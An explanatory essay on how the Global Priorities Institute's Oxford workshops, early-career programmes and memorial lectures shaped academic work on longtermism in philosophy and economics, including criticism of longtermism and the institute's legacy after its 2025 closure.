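# How the Global Priorities Institute's workshops and lectures influenced academic philosophy and economics

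## What did the Global Priorities Institute organise, and for whom?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied how to do the most good with limited resources. It opened in January 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as founding director and closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing page, *History of GPI*, gives no reason for the closure. GPI worked mainly in philosophy and economics, and later added some psychology. It had 15 full-time researchers by late 2021, but much of its effort went into people who worked elsewhere. It held workshops, invited graduate students and professors to visit, and hosted a distinguished lecture series in each of its two main disciplines.

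The institute had close ties to effective altruism, a movement with its own donors and organisations that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Wiblin and Harris (2018), writing for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, described GPI's mission in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* as developing effective altruism within academia. In an update that year, however, the Global Priorities Institute (2018) said it wanted to found global priorities research as an academic field, so that policymakers and intergovernmental bodies could act on what would improve the world most. The same workshop could serve both aims, but it would succeed at the first if professors came to share the movement's outlook, and at the second if they worked on the field's questions, even if their answers were unwelcome.

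Global priorities research is academic work on how to do the most good with limited resources. The field is broad, and speakers at GPI's workshops talked about meat-eating, tax relief on charitable gifts and deaths from climate change. By the end of 2018, however, the institute had settled on longtermism as its main subject, and in its first full academic year every researcher there had at least one project centrally related to longtermism.

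### Longtermism and the case for it

In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. "Long-term" here means thousands or even millions of years, whereas climate policy usually looks ahead decades or a century.

In its early years, the Global Priorities Institute concentrated on strong longtermism. Its report for 2018–19 summarised this as the thesis that, in a wide class of decisions, the best options in expectation are among the few with the best expected effects on the very long-run future. Anyone who accepts this can often ignore an action's shorter-run effects when choosing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the case for strong longtermism june 2021 update*, compares that wording with its replacement, which covers only the most important decisions that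 people face today.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), a GPI working paper, rests on two premises. The first is that the expected number of future lives is enormous. If humanity has even a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number is 100 trillion (10¹⁴). Some chance of settling space or creating digital minds raises it much further, and Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. The second premise is that people alive now can predictably improve that future, for instance by making early extinction less likely. According to Thornley's *Summary*, GPI's short guide to the paper, spending $250 billion on strengthening healthcare systems against pandemics would cut the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by about 1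 in 2.2 million, or some 200 million extra lives in expectation for each $100. The best options for helping people in the near term save about 0.025 lives for the same money. If both premises hold, effects on the far future far outweigh all others in the comparison.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of 10²⁴ future lives. With 10¹⁴ instead, the same pandemic spending yields about 0.02 expected lives per $100, slightly fewer than the near-term options. Some philosophers also object in principle that it matters to make lives good but not to create good lives, and on that view extinction is a much smaller loss. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can improve the far future in other ways, such as steering the development of artificial superintelligence. Another objection is that nobody can foresee the distant effects of an action. They treat fanaticism as one of the most pressing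 objections, because the argument may imply that a donor should give up near-certain help for many people in return for a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They tentatively reply that refusing to chase small chances has implausible consequences of its own, and that the chances in question may not be so small.

The argument so far is about which actions are best. To reach a conclusion about what people ought to do, they add the premise that when some actions have far better effects than the rest, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and break no serious moral constraint, the agent should perform one of them. A philosopher can accept all the numbers above and still reject this premise, and one of GPI's own early working papers argued that there are strong grounds for rejecting it.

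### The workshops

GPI said it held events because it wanted academics elsewhere, not only its own staff, to produce global priorities research. It put a lot of effort into finding people with related interests who might be willing to move into the area. The Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research, a series that began in March 2019, were one of its main ways of doing this.

A typical workshop lasted two days, and both GPI staff and outsiders presented work in progress. Some speakers gave conventional academic talks on fairly developed papers, while others took ten minutes, or even three, to outline an idea they had barely begun to work on. The short slots made it easy to try out an idea in front of people from another discipline, and GPI thought the informal conversation around the talks was very effective at helping participants find collaborators.

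The programme for the Global Priorities Institute's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists thirty titled talks and a 40-minute block of speed talks over two days in July 2019, with two parallel sessions on the first afternoon. William MacAskill compared ways of influencing the long-term future, such as reducing extinction risk and speeding up economic growth. Heather Browning asked how to measure animal suffering. David Bernard asked how to estimate the effect of a childhood cash transfer on adult income without waiting twenty years for the data, a problem familiar to development economists. He used an intermediate result, such as test scores at age 11, as a stand-in. Economists could care about this question without being longtermists, and talks like this gave them a reason to come.

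During the pandemic the workshops moved online and grew to three days. The Global Priorities Institute's *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists up to four parallel sessions in an afternoon for the June 2021 meeting, and informal networking before, between and after the talks. The economist Robert Pindyck gave a keynote on climate and other catastrophes. Two philosophers raised difficulties for longtermism. David Thorstad, then a GPI postdoc, argued that strong longtermism holds in fewer decisions than people often suppose, and Joe Roussos asked how to plan for a far future full of possibilities nobody has yet thought of.

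Attendance was mainly by invitation, although GPI sometimes took applications. The Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research* sets out the selection criteria. Organisers looked for a genuine interest in the subject, a background that suited the particular workshop and a good academic record. They also wanted a balance of disciplines and demographic groups. They preferred senior researchers, especially at the smaller workshops, because the field was heavily skewed towards junior ones, though students could still apply. This preference makes sense if the goal is to establish a field, since professors supervise doctorates and sit on hiring committees. But choosing people who were already interested makes the workshops' influence harder to estimate, because an attendee who went on to publish on longtermism might well have done so anyway.

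The best attendance figures cover the academic year 2020–21, when GPI ran three workshops, all online. According to the Global Priorities Institute's report for that year, 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside the institute took part, and 23 of the economists and 25 of the philosophers gave presentations. Economists were about a third of the outside participants but nearly half of the outside presenters. GPI had been trying to build up its economics side, which its founders, all philosophers, had found harder, and the programmes seem to have favoured economists as speakers. These figures probably overstate the series' reach a little, because joining an online meeting costs much less than travelling to Oxford, an advantage GPI itself noted. GPI also admitted that it had no agreed quantitative indicators of its progress, and a project to design some stalled when its research manager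 resigned.

The same report described low demographic diversity, with "a heavy preponderance of white males", at GPI and in the academic fields and movement around it. GPI feared a feedback loop in which this lack of diversity would put off researchers from under-represented groups. It began with gender, setting targets for women's participation in its workshops and visitor programmes that were somewhat above the proportion of women in the disciplines it drew from. GPI said it met the targets in most cases but gave no figures. It later added events for students from under-represented groups. One of these, announced in GPI's *Open Student Workshop on Global Priorities Research (OSW-GPR)*, ran for four days in June 2023 and combined individual coaching with a place at the 12th Oxford workshop.

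The closing page gives a total of 20 workshops, but the numbered Oxford series had reached only its 15th by December 2024. GPI cancelled the 4th, planned for March 2020, because of the pandemic, so the series accounts for 14. Some of the other six must be events outside the series, such as an early workshop on the economics of catastrophe and the 2023 student workshop. GPI's *Embracing diversity* also mentions "a range of workshops" for under-represented students and researchers, and the summer programmes ended in their own conferences. Together these could easily make up the difference, but GPI never published a breakdown.

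### Summer programmes and senior visits

Researchers spent two days at a GPI workshop, but a month or more on its summer programme for early-career academics. The programme first ran in 2018. In 2019, as the Early Career Conference Programme, it hosted 14 people for up to about eight weeks, and by 2021 it had 26 participants and a fixed length of four weeks. Each participant did a research project supervised by a GPI researcher, often on a subject unconnected with their earlier work, and presented it at a closing conference.

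The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) invited doctoral students, postdocs and early-career faculty in philosophy and economics to apply for its 2022 summer school. GPI covered travel and accommodation, and the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, a separate organisation with a closely related mission, offered £5,000 stipends to those who were not yet postdocs. Applicants sent a one-page proposal and a statement about their interest in global priorities research, effective altruism or both. The summer school was also a recruitment channel, and GPI said openly in the call that it particularly wanted people who might move into the area for the longer term, either on its own staff or in posts elsewhere.

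In 2023 the programme merged with Forethought's fellowship to become the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship. As the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) later described it, fellows spent their four weeks developing a research proposal. Those who completed the project could present it at GPI's June workshop a year later and compete for a prize. This seems better than asking for results within the month, since it gave fellows a reason to continue after they went home. GPI ran no fellowship in 2024 and scheduled the next for June and July 2025, the institute's last two months.

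More senior academics visited on looser terms. Ten came in 2018–19 for varying periods, most in summer so that they overlapped with the younger researchers. In 2020–21 GPI hosted eight remotely, four from each discipline, who commented on drafts in its work-in-progress groups. By the end of the year, five of the eight were either collaborating with GPI staff or pursuing their own projects that fitted its agenda very closely. That proportion is high, but GPI had sought out academics whose interests were especially close to its own. The philosopher Stefan Riedener, quoted in GPI's *Current job openings*, said that conversations during his visit had taken him further than weeks or months of thinking alone would have. His comment describes the purpose of the visits, though GPI chose it to attract applicants, so it is not a neutral sample.

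### The Parfit and Atkinson lectures

The two lecture series had the widest intended audience. GPI and Oxford's Department of Economics established the Atkinson Memorial Lecture in 2018 to commemorate Tony Atkinson, an economist known for his work on inequality. According to the University of Oxford's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025*, it aims to encourage academic economists to do research on global prioritisation. Yew-Kwang Ng gave the first lecture. GPI set up the Parfit Memorial Lecture on its own, with the same aim for philosophers. It is named after Derek Parfit, whose work on obligations to future people underlies much of the longtermist literature, and Lara Buchak gave the first lecture in May 2019. The host's standing mattered because an economist with no interest in effective altruism might still attend a distinguished lecture that the economics department had helped establish.

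GPI also timed its events so that people who came for one could attend others. In 2022 the early-career programme ran from 6 June to 1 July, the Parfit lecture was on 16 June and the 10th Oxford workshop was on 27 and 28 June. A doctoral student who came for the month could hear the lecture, attend the workshop and discuss both with a supervisor. In June 2025, weeks before it closed, GPI organised its last Parfit lecture jointly with the Uehiro Oxford Institute, another centre at the university. The Uehiro Oxford Institute has since taken over the series, according to the University of Oxford's *The Parfit Memorial Lectures*.

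## Which publications can be traced to the workshops and lectures?

The long publication list on the closing page of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a poor guide to what its events produced. It mixes papers by GPI staff with papers by research affiliates (academics employed elsewhere whom GPI listed as associated with it) and by outsiders who contributed to its working paper series. The mix differs a lot between disciplines. Of the 40 entries under the philosophy heading that covers longtermism and population ethics, 32 have at least one author who worked at GPI. Of the 43 papers under six economics headings, only 15 do, and another 21 have an affiliate among their authors but nobody from the staff. These 21 include Millner's 2020 paper on discount rates in the *American Economic Review* and Eden's 2023 paper on the same subject in *Econometrica*. GPI may have influenced both, but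 economists who study discounting could easily have written them without it.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) tried only once to say how many outside papers it had prompted. In its update for 2021, it reported that external authors had contributed eight papers to its series that year, four in philosophy and four in economics, and that several were "a fairly direct result" of contact with GPI, for example during a visit. It did not name those papers. Several out of eight is a decent share, but the figure covers a single year and GPI was judging its own success. Its other measures were crude, such as the number of papers published regardless of quality.

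Matching workshop programmes to later papers gives firmer results, but only for a few papers. David Bernard spoke in July 2019 on estimating long-run effects from intermediate ones, the subject of a 2023 working paper that Bernard wrote with two GPI researchers. The workshop may have brought the three together. David Thorstad's talk in June 2021 is weaker evidence of the workshops' influence. Thorstad made the same argument in a working paper that year, "The Scope of Longtermism", but was already a GPI postdoc and would presumably have written it anyway. Robert Pindyck and Joe Roussos spoke at the same workshop and have nothing on the list, though they may have published elsewhere.

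### The memorial lectures

The lectures are easier to trace to publications than the workshops, because each had one speaker and an announced subject. The last column of the table gives the later publication that most closely matches each lecture.

| Lecture | Speaker | Title | Later publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit 2019 | Lara Buchak | Should effective altruism focus on global health or existential threats? | Article in *Utilitas*, 2023 |
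| Parfit 2021 | H. Orri Stefánsson | Should welfare equality be a global priority? | Joint article with Nebel, 2022; the paper predates the lecture |
| Parfit 2022 | Jeffrey Sanford Russell | Problems for Intergenerational Equity | None on GPI's list |
| Parfit 2023 | Katie Steele | Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation | None on GPI's list |
| Parfit 2024 | Theron Pummer | Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem | GPI working paper with the same title, 2024 |
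| Parfit 2025 | Jacob Nebel | The Procreation Asymmetry: Some Puzzles (provisional) | None on GPI's list |
| Atkinson 2018 | Yew-Kwang Ng | Global Extinction and Animal Welfare (title as published) | Article in *Global Policy*, 2019 |
| Atkinson 2019 | Marc Fleurbaey | Valuing (far) future generations | None with this title on GPI's list |
| Atkinson 2021 | Charles Jones | The Past and Future of Economic Growth | Paper already under way; not on GPI's list |
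| Atkinson 2022 | Ingela Alger | Evolutionary foundations of morality and altruism | None on GPI's list |
| Atkinson 2023 | Christian Gollier | The economics of discounting and carbon valuation | None on GPI's list |
| Atkinson 2024 | Daron Acemoglu | Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI | None on GPI's list |
| Atkinson 2025 | Jeffrey Ely | Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence | None on GPI's list |

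GPI left the best-documented link off its list. Ng (2018) says that *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* is based on the inaugural Atkinson lecture, and *Global Policy* published the paper the next year as a keynote (Ng, 2019). Even here, the lecture explains the article better than Ng's interest in the subject, since the pages on climate catastrophe draw partly on a 2016 paper.

For Buchak the evidence is the content. Oxford Talks announced a lecture on global health and existential threats. In the transcript from the Global Priorities Institute (2019), however, Buchak opens by asking how risk and uncertainty should affect charitable giving. That is almost exactly the question of a later GPI working paper, Buchak (2022), and of the published article, Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*

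The standard theory of choice under uncertainty weights each possible result by its probability. Buchak instead starts from the worst result and weights each improvement by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose a day at the beach is worth 2 if the weather is cold (a 20% chance), 3 if it is warm (40%) and 6 if it is hot (40%). Its expected value is 4. A cautious person might square the probabilities. The first 2 is certain and counts in full, the extra 1 for at least warm weather has an 80% chance and gets a weight of 0.64, and the extra 3 for hot weather has a 40% chance and gets a weight of 0.16. The total is 3.12. This kind of caution can give a donor reason to split money between charities, or to choose a small but certain good over a slim chance of a large one. Buchak had defended the theory since at least 2013, so GPI can take credit at most for its application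 to giving.

Stefánsson's 2021 lecture for the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, drew on an existing paper with Nebel, whose results the lecture's abstract cites. Most people would let one generation accept a slight loss so that a distant one could gain enormously. Stefánsson and Nebel prove that egalitarians who accept this trade-off must give up some seemingly reasonable aversion to inequality when the differences in welfare are small. The lecture cannot have prompted the paper, but GPI might have, because Stefánsson visited the institute regularly.

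Pummer's case looks simpler, since the lecture and the Global Priorities Institute working paper, *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024), share a title and a year. Their subject is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. For example, a climate policy changes who is born, so it may make things better without being better for any particular future person. In the paper's abstract, Pummer argues that people can still have a duty to reduce future suffering, but never a duty merely to increase future happiness. It is unclear whether the invitation to lecture led to the paper or resulted from it. Pummer had already edited a book on effective altruism with Hilary Greaves in 2019, so the lecture did not introduce Pummer to the field.

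The Parfit lecturers were free to depart from GPI's views. In the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Problems for Intergenerational Equity*, Russell promised to present paradoxes for the principle that benefits to future people count as much as benefits to people alive now. Much of the longtermist case depends on that principle. Steele, in the Global Priorities Institute's *Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation* (2023), denied that risk aversion as usually understood is a convincing moral reason for choice, which conflicts with the sort of caution that Buchak had allowed for. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025), Nebel discussed the asymmetry between reasons not to create miserable lives and reasons to create happy ones.

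Among the economists, only Ng clearly defended the longtermist priority. Ng put avoiding extinction first, because extinction would destroy many centuries of expected welfare and survivors might become far happier through brain stimulation or genetic engineering. But Ng's second priority was animal welfare, where people can do much good cheaply and with near certainty. Ng also thought catastrophic climate change was a better focus for now than artificial superintelligence.

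Two other economists spoke on questions that longtermists need answered. Fleurbaey discussed how to value the interests of people in the far future in *Valuing (far) future generations* (2019). Gollier discussed what discount rate to apply to very distant climate damage in *The economics of discounting and carbon valuation under deep uncertainties* (Global Priorities Institute, 2023). The rate matters greatly because at 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about 1/21,000 of the same benefit today. An economist can study discounting without accepting longtermism.

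The remaining lectures had less to do with GPI's research. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2022* (2022), Alger explained how natural selection can favour partly moral preferences, a subject Alger had published on since at least 2013. In the Oxford Department of Economics' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2024* (2024), Acemoglu warned that AI was sidelining people and widening the gap between workers with and without degrees. The University of Oxford announced Ely's lecture on AI without an abstract. Speakers like these probably made GPI look more respectable to other economists, but agreeing to give a memorial lecture does not imply that they endorsed longtermism.

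In the abstract for the Oxford Department of Economics' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2021* (2021), Jones already writes of "this paper", so the growth theory was under way. Three years later Jones published "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" in *American Economic Review: Insights*, and GPI lists Jones as an affiliate. The lecture may have influenced that article, but Leopold Aschenbrenner had built a model of existential risk on a 2016 paper by Jones the year before the lecture, so at that point the influence ran from Jones to the longtermists.

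### *Essays on Longtermism*

The edited volume is the largest publication to which GPI's workshops, lectures, early-career programme and visits may have contributed. By late 2021 GPI had promises of 33 chapters, 29 of them from outside authors, and Oxford University Press had accepted the proposal. Greaves and colleagues published the book on 2 September 2025, with an introduction and 30 chapters over 608 pages. According to the staff marks on GPI's closing list, ten chapters have at least one author who worked at GPI and twenty have none. That is a smaller outside share than GPI expected in 2021, but the counts are not quite comparable because GPI staff wrote several of the ten chapters with outside authors.

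Many contributors had been to GPI's events. Heather Browning, who spoke on animal suffering at the July 2019 workshop, wrote a chapter with Walter Veit on longtermism and animals. Bernard wrote one with Eva Vivalt on forecasting the far future. Stefan Riedener, the visitor who praised GPI's conversations, wrote about reasons to care less about far-future people. Stefánsson and Steele each contributed a chapter, although Steele may well have promised it before giving the Parfit lecture in 2023. The events seem to have given the editors a pool of people to invite. It is harder to say whether the events changed what those people worked on, given how GPI chose its guests.

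"The Case for Strong Longtermism", GPI's most important working paper, also appeared as a chapter in the volume. GPI lists no journal version. The volume went through peer review, but one of the paper's authors also co-edited it, so the paper's inclusion is weaker evidence of the wider profession's judgement than acceptance by an independent journal would be.

Scholars have only begun to respond to the book. The Portobello Bookshop, which sells it, credits a review in *Utilitas* to B.V.E. Hyde. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum responded quickly. In a *Summary thread* (2025), authors introduced their chapters to people considering entering a competition to respond to them. *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find* asks of each essay whether it offers something both new and useful for deciding what to do. To check that this standard is not too harsh, it lists older ideas that would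 meet it, including longtermism.

### Criticism from GPI's own staff and guests

Much of the work on GPI's list argues against longtermism or raises problems for it. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, Pettigrew grants the longtermist's values and changes only the rule for handling risk. Most efforts to make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one slightly more likely. Someone who maximises expected value can accept that risk, but someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may not. Pettigrew shows that, with the same probabilities and values, the more risk-averse person should want humanity to end sooner. Pettigrew adds that morality requires such a risk-averse rule, so a longtermist cannot dismiss the result as a personal preference about risk.

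*The Monist* published this paper in 2024, along with Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of definitions that began as a 2023 GPI working paper. Both almost certainly belong to the special issue on the philosophy of existential risk announced by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on the subject. Their article numbers are consecutive, and the next number belongs to a paper in the April 2024 issue, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* disputes the case for hastening extinction. It describes a choice between two policies, one of which gives each of two people their preferred gamble. The other produces the same benefits in every possible state of the world, though the recipients may be swapped. An impartial planner who looks only at outcomes has no reason to prefer either policy, so it is hard to derive a cautious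 rule for the planner from people's own caution.

Thorstad's criticism is more damaging in one respect, because it does not depend on an unusual theory of risk. Thorstad first circulated it at GPI in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published the later version, *High risk, low reward* (2023). Thorstad criticizes a pair of beliefs that often go together: that humanity faces a high risk of extinction, and that reducing the risk is therefore astronomically valuable.

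Suppose that each century of human life has the same value and that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The future then has an expected value of four centuries, because humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and survival is worth five centuries (this one plus an expected four after it). Halving this century's risk to 10%, with later risks unchanged, raises the expected value to 90% of five, or 4.5 centuries, a gain of half a century.

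An optimist who puts the risk at 2% gets the same gain. At that risk, survival is worth 50 centuries, and cutting this century's risk to 1% raises the expected value from 49 centuries to 49.5. The pessimist removes a bigger risk but saves a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. In general, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *f* centuries, so even eliminating it would add only one. However, a cut of one percentage point adds only 0.05 centuries at the pessimist's 20% risk, compared with 0.5 at the optimist's 2%.

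These sums are far below the 10²⁴ future lives that Greaves and MacAskill assume. With ten billion lives a century and a constant 20% risk each century, the expected number of future lives is about 40 billion.

Thorstad then looks for assumptions that would make reducing risk very valuable even if the risk is high, as the pessimist believes. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 49,950 present centuries when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, starting from 20%, is worth about 0.56 of a century. Only the assumption that the danger will soon pass helps much. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% thereafter, a 10% cut now is worth 16 centuries, and if the later risk is 0.01%, it is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth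 only three centuries, even with a later risk of 0.01%.

So the pessimist needs a reason to think that the risk will soon fall a very long way. Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but do not explain how wisdom would reduce the risk so far or so fast. In Aschenbrenner's model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk dwindles. But the risk in that model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety research can also backfire, because anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could deflect one towards it.

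Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, which some longtermists would consider the most likely way for it to end. There is also an obvious reply from expected value. If there is just a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century, a 10% cut in risk now is still worth about 160 centuries by Thorstad's formula. This reply preserves the astronomical stakes only by relying on a small chance of an enormous benefit, which won't reassure a reader already worried about fanaticism.

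Thorstad extended the attack in two other papers. "Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" (Thorstad 2023) argues that longtermists inflate the value of reducing risk by treating one period's risk as if it were the risk for all time, by ignoring other dangers and by neglecting how populations change. "The Scope of Longtermism", which matches the 2021 workshop talk, mainly argues that few options benefit the far future enough to outweigh everything else. *Ethics* published the first paper in 2024, and the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted the second. In "Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks" (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended the case for reducing extinction risk.

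Acceptance by journals like these is good evidence of academic standing, because it means that referees thought the arguments original and careful enough to deserve other philosophers' time. But referees can recommend a paper while thinking its conclusion false, so acceptance is poor evidence of agreement, and the same journals have published work on opposite sides. *Ethics* published Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defence of Fanaticism", which supports a principle that longtermists may need, two years before it published Thorstad's paper on longtermists' mistakes. Some of the attention is openly hostile. The Royal Institute of Philosophy chose Alice Crary for its 2025 Dublin City Lecture, and its journal *Philosophy* has since published the text as "Longtermism is Ideological Cover for the Harms of AI".

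## Did other universities and the economics profession take the subject up?

Acceptance by a good journal shows that referees found a paper interesting, but universities can still ignore its subject. Better evidence that they took up global priorities research would be the jobs that researchers from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) found, the research groups that other universities set up, and the events that continued after GPI closed in July 2025. Jobs are the weakest evidence, because departments seldom tell the people they hire what to study. A funded research group shows that somebody wanted work on the subject, though GPI may not have influenced it. Events that continued after GPI closed show that interest lasted, though perhaps only among a few people.

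### Jobs

David Thorstad and Jacob Barrett, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Hilary Greaves, are now assistant professors at Vanderbilt University. Thorstad's university profile, *David Thorstad*, describes research on altruistic decision making and the ethics of emerging technologies. Barrett moved to Vanderbilt in August 2023, according to *Jacob Barrett CV*. Most of the work that Barrett describes in *Jacob Barrett* concerns social reform, such as how institutions change and when individuals should help change them. Barrett wrote about similar questions at GPI, but a philosopher can pursue them without an interest in the far future.

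Christian Tarsney, a former assistant director for philosophy at GPI, was due to become an assistant professor at the University of Toronto the month GPI closed. His profile lists research interests very close to GPI's, including tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes and choices that affect the size of the future population.

GPI's economics alumni are harder to follow. It employed predoctoral fellows, who typically spend a year or two on research before starting a doctorate. GPI lists 14 placements for them: two each at Chicago, the London School of Economics and MIT (including one at MIT's business school), and one each at Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich. These are strong placements, but GPI did not say how many fellows there were in total. It also gave no names or research topics, so former fellows may now work on unrelated subjects,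 such as labour markets.

### Research groups at other universities

The Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin, a network of researchers who study fertility, population size and long-term social welfare, seems to have had closer ties to GPI than any other university group. Its director, the economist Dean Spears, is a GPI affiliate. The initiative's *People* page also lists two senior research affiliates of GPI, managing director Kevin Kuruc and Tarsney, who worked there between GPI and Toronto.

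The two groups also wrote together. The Population Wellbeing Initiative says in *New to PWI’s Research?* that it led a 2021 joint statement on the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Greaves, MacAskill and Tarsney were among its authors. Kuruc later wrote a working paper, "The Speed of History", with a GPI economist.

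Even so, the initiative seems to have developed alongside GPI rather than out of it. GPI has not claimed any part in founding it, and much of the initiative's programme is ordinary demography. CSDE's job notice, *Postdoctoral Scholar* (2022), lists fertility decisions, care work and reproductive technologies among its examples. The initiative's money probably came from Elon Musk, who has long warned of population collapse. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Foundation Made One Of Its Biggest Ever Donations. See Details* (2023), which relays a Bloomberg report, puts the gift at $10 million in 2021. The foundation's tax filing mentions only support for "research programs", according to The College Fix's *Research from the funded group supports Musk’s concerns over declining fertility*. Bloomberg linked the gift to the initiative through interviews and academic documents, and the university declined to comment.

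At GPI's workshop in June 2023, the influence seems to have run from the Texas economists to Oxford, since the economists brought their own subject, depopulation, and wanted longtermists to adopt it. Spears, Kuruc and two co-authors held a symposium on it, and the abstracts appear in the Global Priorities Institute's *12th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. Sangita Vyas presented projections in which four-fifths of all human births have already happened if fertility never recovers to replacement level. On the usual estimate of about 120 billion births so far, that leaves roughly 30 billion to come, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism assumes at least 10²⁴ future lives. Spears urged longtermists to start talking to population scientists.

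The same workshop opened with a panel of six research groups: GPI, the Texas initiative, and four others working on law, psychology, wild animal welfare, and the ethics of different kinds of minds. GPI gave the other groups a place to meet, which is useful to a young field, but their presence on the panel is not evidence that GPI helped create them.

A smaller project at the University of Bristol, The Foundations of Longtermism, may be better evidence of academic uptake, because its funder has no obvious stake in whether longtermism is true. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research in many disciplines, pays for it. PhilJobs' *Postdoctoral Researcher on Foundations of Longtermism project* advertised a post in decision theory and ethics from September 2024. The project is linked to GPI through its leader, Richard Pettigrew, whose paper on hastening extinction appeared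 in GPI's working paper series, but not to any particular GPI event.

### Events after the closure

Greaves and Andreas Mogensen organised another Oxford workshop for 23 and 24 June 2026, nearly a year after GPI closed. PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* gives affiliations for 23 speakers. Five are at Oxford, and the other 18 come from 15 institutions, some as far away as Hong Kong and Western Australia. Three of the 18 are from the London School of Economics, and Texas, Bristol and Vanderbilt have one each. This is good evidence that a network survived, although it still relied on two of GPI's own philosophers to organise the workshop. The series has also slowed down, as GPI had been holding about two workshops a year and this one came 18 months after the last.

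The organisers said the 2026 talks would address philosophical questions about transformative AI, different kinds of minds and the long-term future. Two years earlier, the Global Priorities Institute's *14th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* had described the subject as closely connected to philosophy, economics and psychology. Some of the 2026 speakers may be economists, since the list gives their universities but not their disciplines, but the invitation gave economists less reason to apply. The announcement names no funder.

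The Parfit lecture has moved to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, but its future is not entirely certain. The University of Oxford still calls it annual. The institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) calls it "biannual", which presumably means every two years, because the latest lecture it mentions is Jacob Nebel's in June 2025. GPI helped to organise that one, so the institute had yet to hold a lecture alone when the report came out in April 2026. The institute's director credits the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education with making all its work possible, so the foundation will presumably pay for future lectures.

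The Atkinson lecture series seems to have ended with GPI. Jeffrey Ely gave the last known lecture on 18 June 2025. INET Oxford's *The Atkinson Conference on Economic and Social Inequality* announces a 2026 conference in honour of the same economist, but other Oxford bodies are running it and it is about inequality.

### Is work done elsewhere a sign of success?

Eva Vivalt, an economist and former director of GPI, argued that a successful institute should expect most research in its field to happen elsewhere. Universities want a range of specialists, so professors with a common interest are usually scattered and have to meet through workshops and collaborations. An institute can gather postdocs in one place, but they eventually become professors at other universities. Vivalt called GPI's own economics and psychology teams "stubs" and said that most of the work GPI supported took place outside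 the institute. She saw this as a sign that global priorities research had matured.

Vivalt is surely right about how universities hire. But economists were studying growth and discounting long before GPI opened, so their work elsewhere is a sign of maturity only if GPI's questions led to more of it or changed its direction. GPI's closure is a rough test of whether the outside network can sustain itself. Philosophers still have a workshop and have been promised a lecture, but economists seem to have lost theirs, and it is no longer clear that the workshop caters to them.

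### Why economists might stay away

Ilan Noy, a professor in Wellington, and Shakked Noy, a doctoral student at MIT, offer an explanation that has little to do with GPI. In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics* (2022), which became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, they argue that economists put too much weight on what George Akerlof calls "hardness", preferring mathematics to verbal argument, numbers to interviews, and causal estimates to description or forecasts.

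In their account, almost every economics paper is one of three kinds. Theory papers prove general results about abstract mechanisms. Empirical papers estimate the effect of one change on one outcome, such as the effect of class size on later earnings. Structural papers model a particular system and use estimates to predict what would happen under a different policy. A study of how to govern advanced AI fits none of these well, because it might need expert forecasts, historical cases and detailed knowledge of particular institutions. Most large datasets begin in the 1980s or 1990s, and they contain little about catastrophes that have never happened.

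Career incentives reinforce the habit. Publishing in one of five journals (the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*) does more for an economist's chance of tenure than any other achievement. Books and papers in other disciplines' journals count for much less. Noy and Noy conclude that longtermist research is a bad career move for a doctoral student who wants a tenure-track job. They say they are pessimistic about initiatives like GPI's programmes for economics students, and would rather try to persuade the senior economists who edit journals and influence hiring. GPI did some of this too, through the Atkinson lecture and its preference for senior researchers at workshops.

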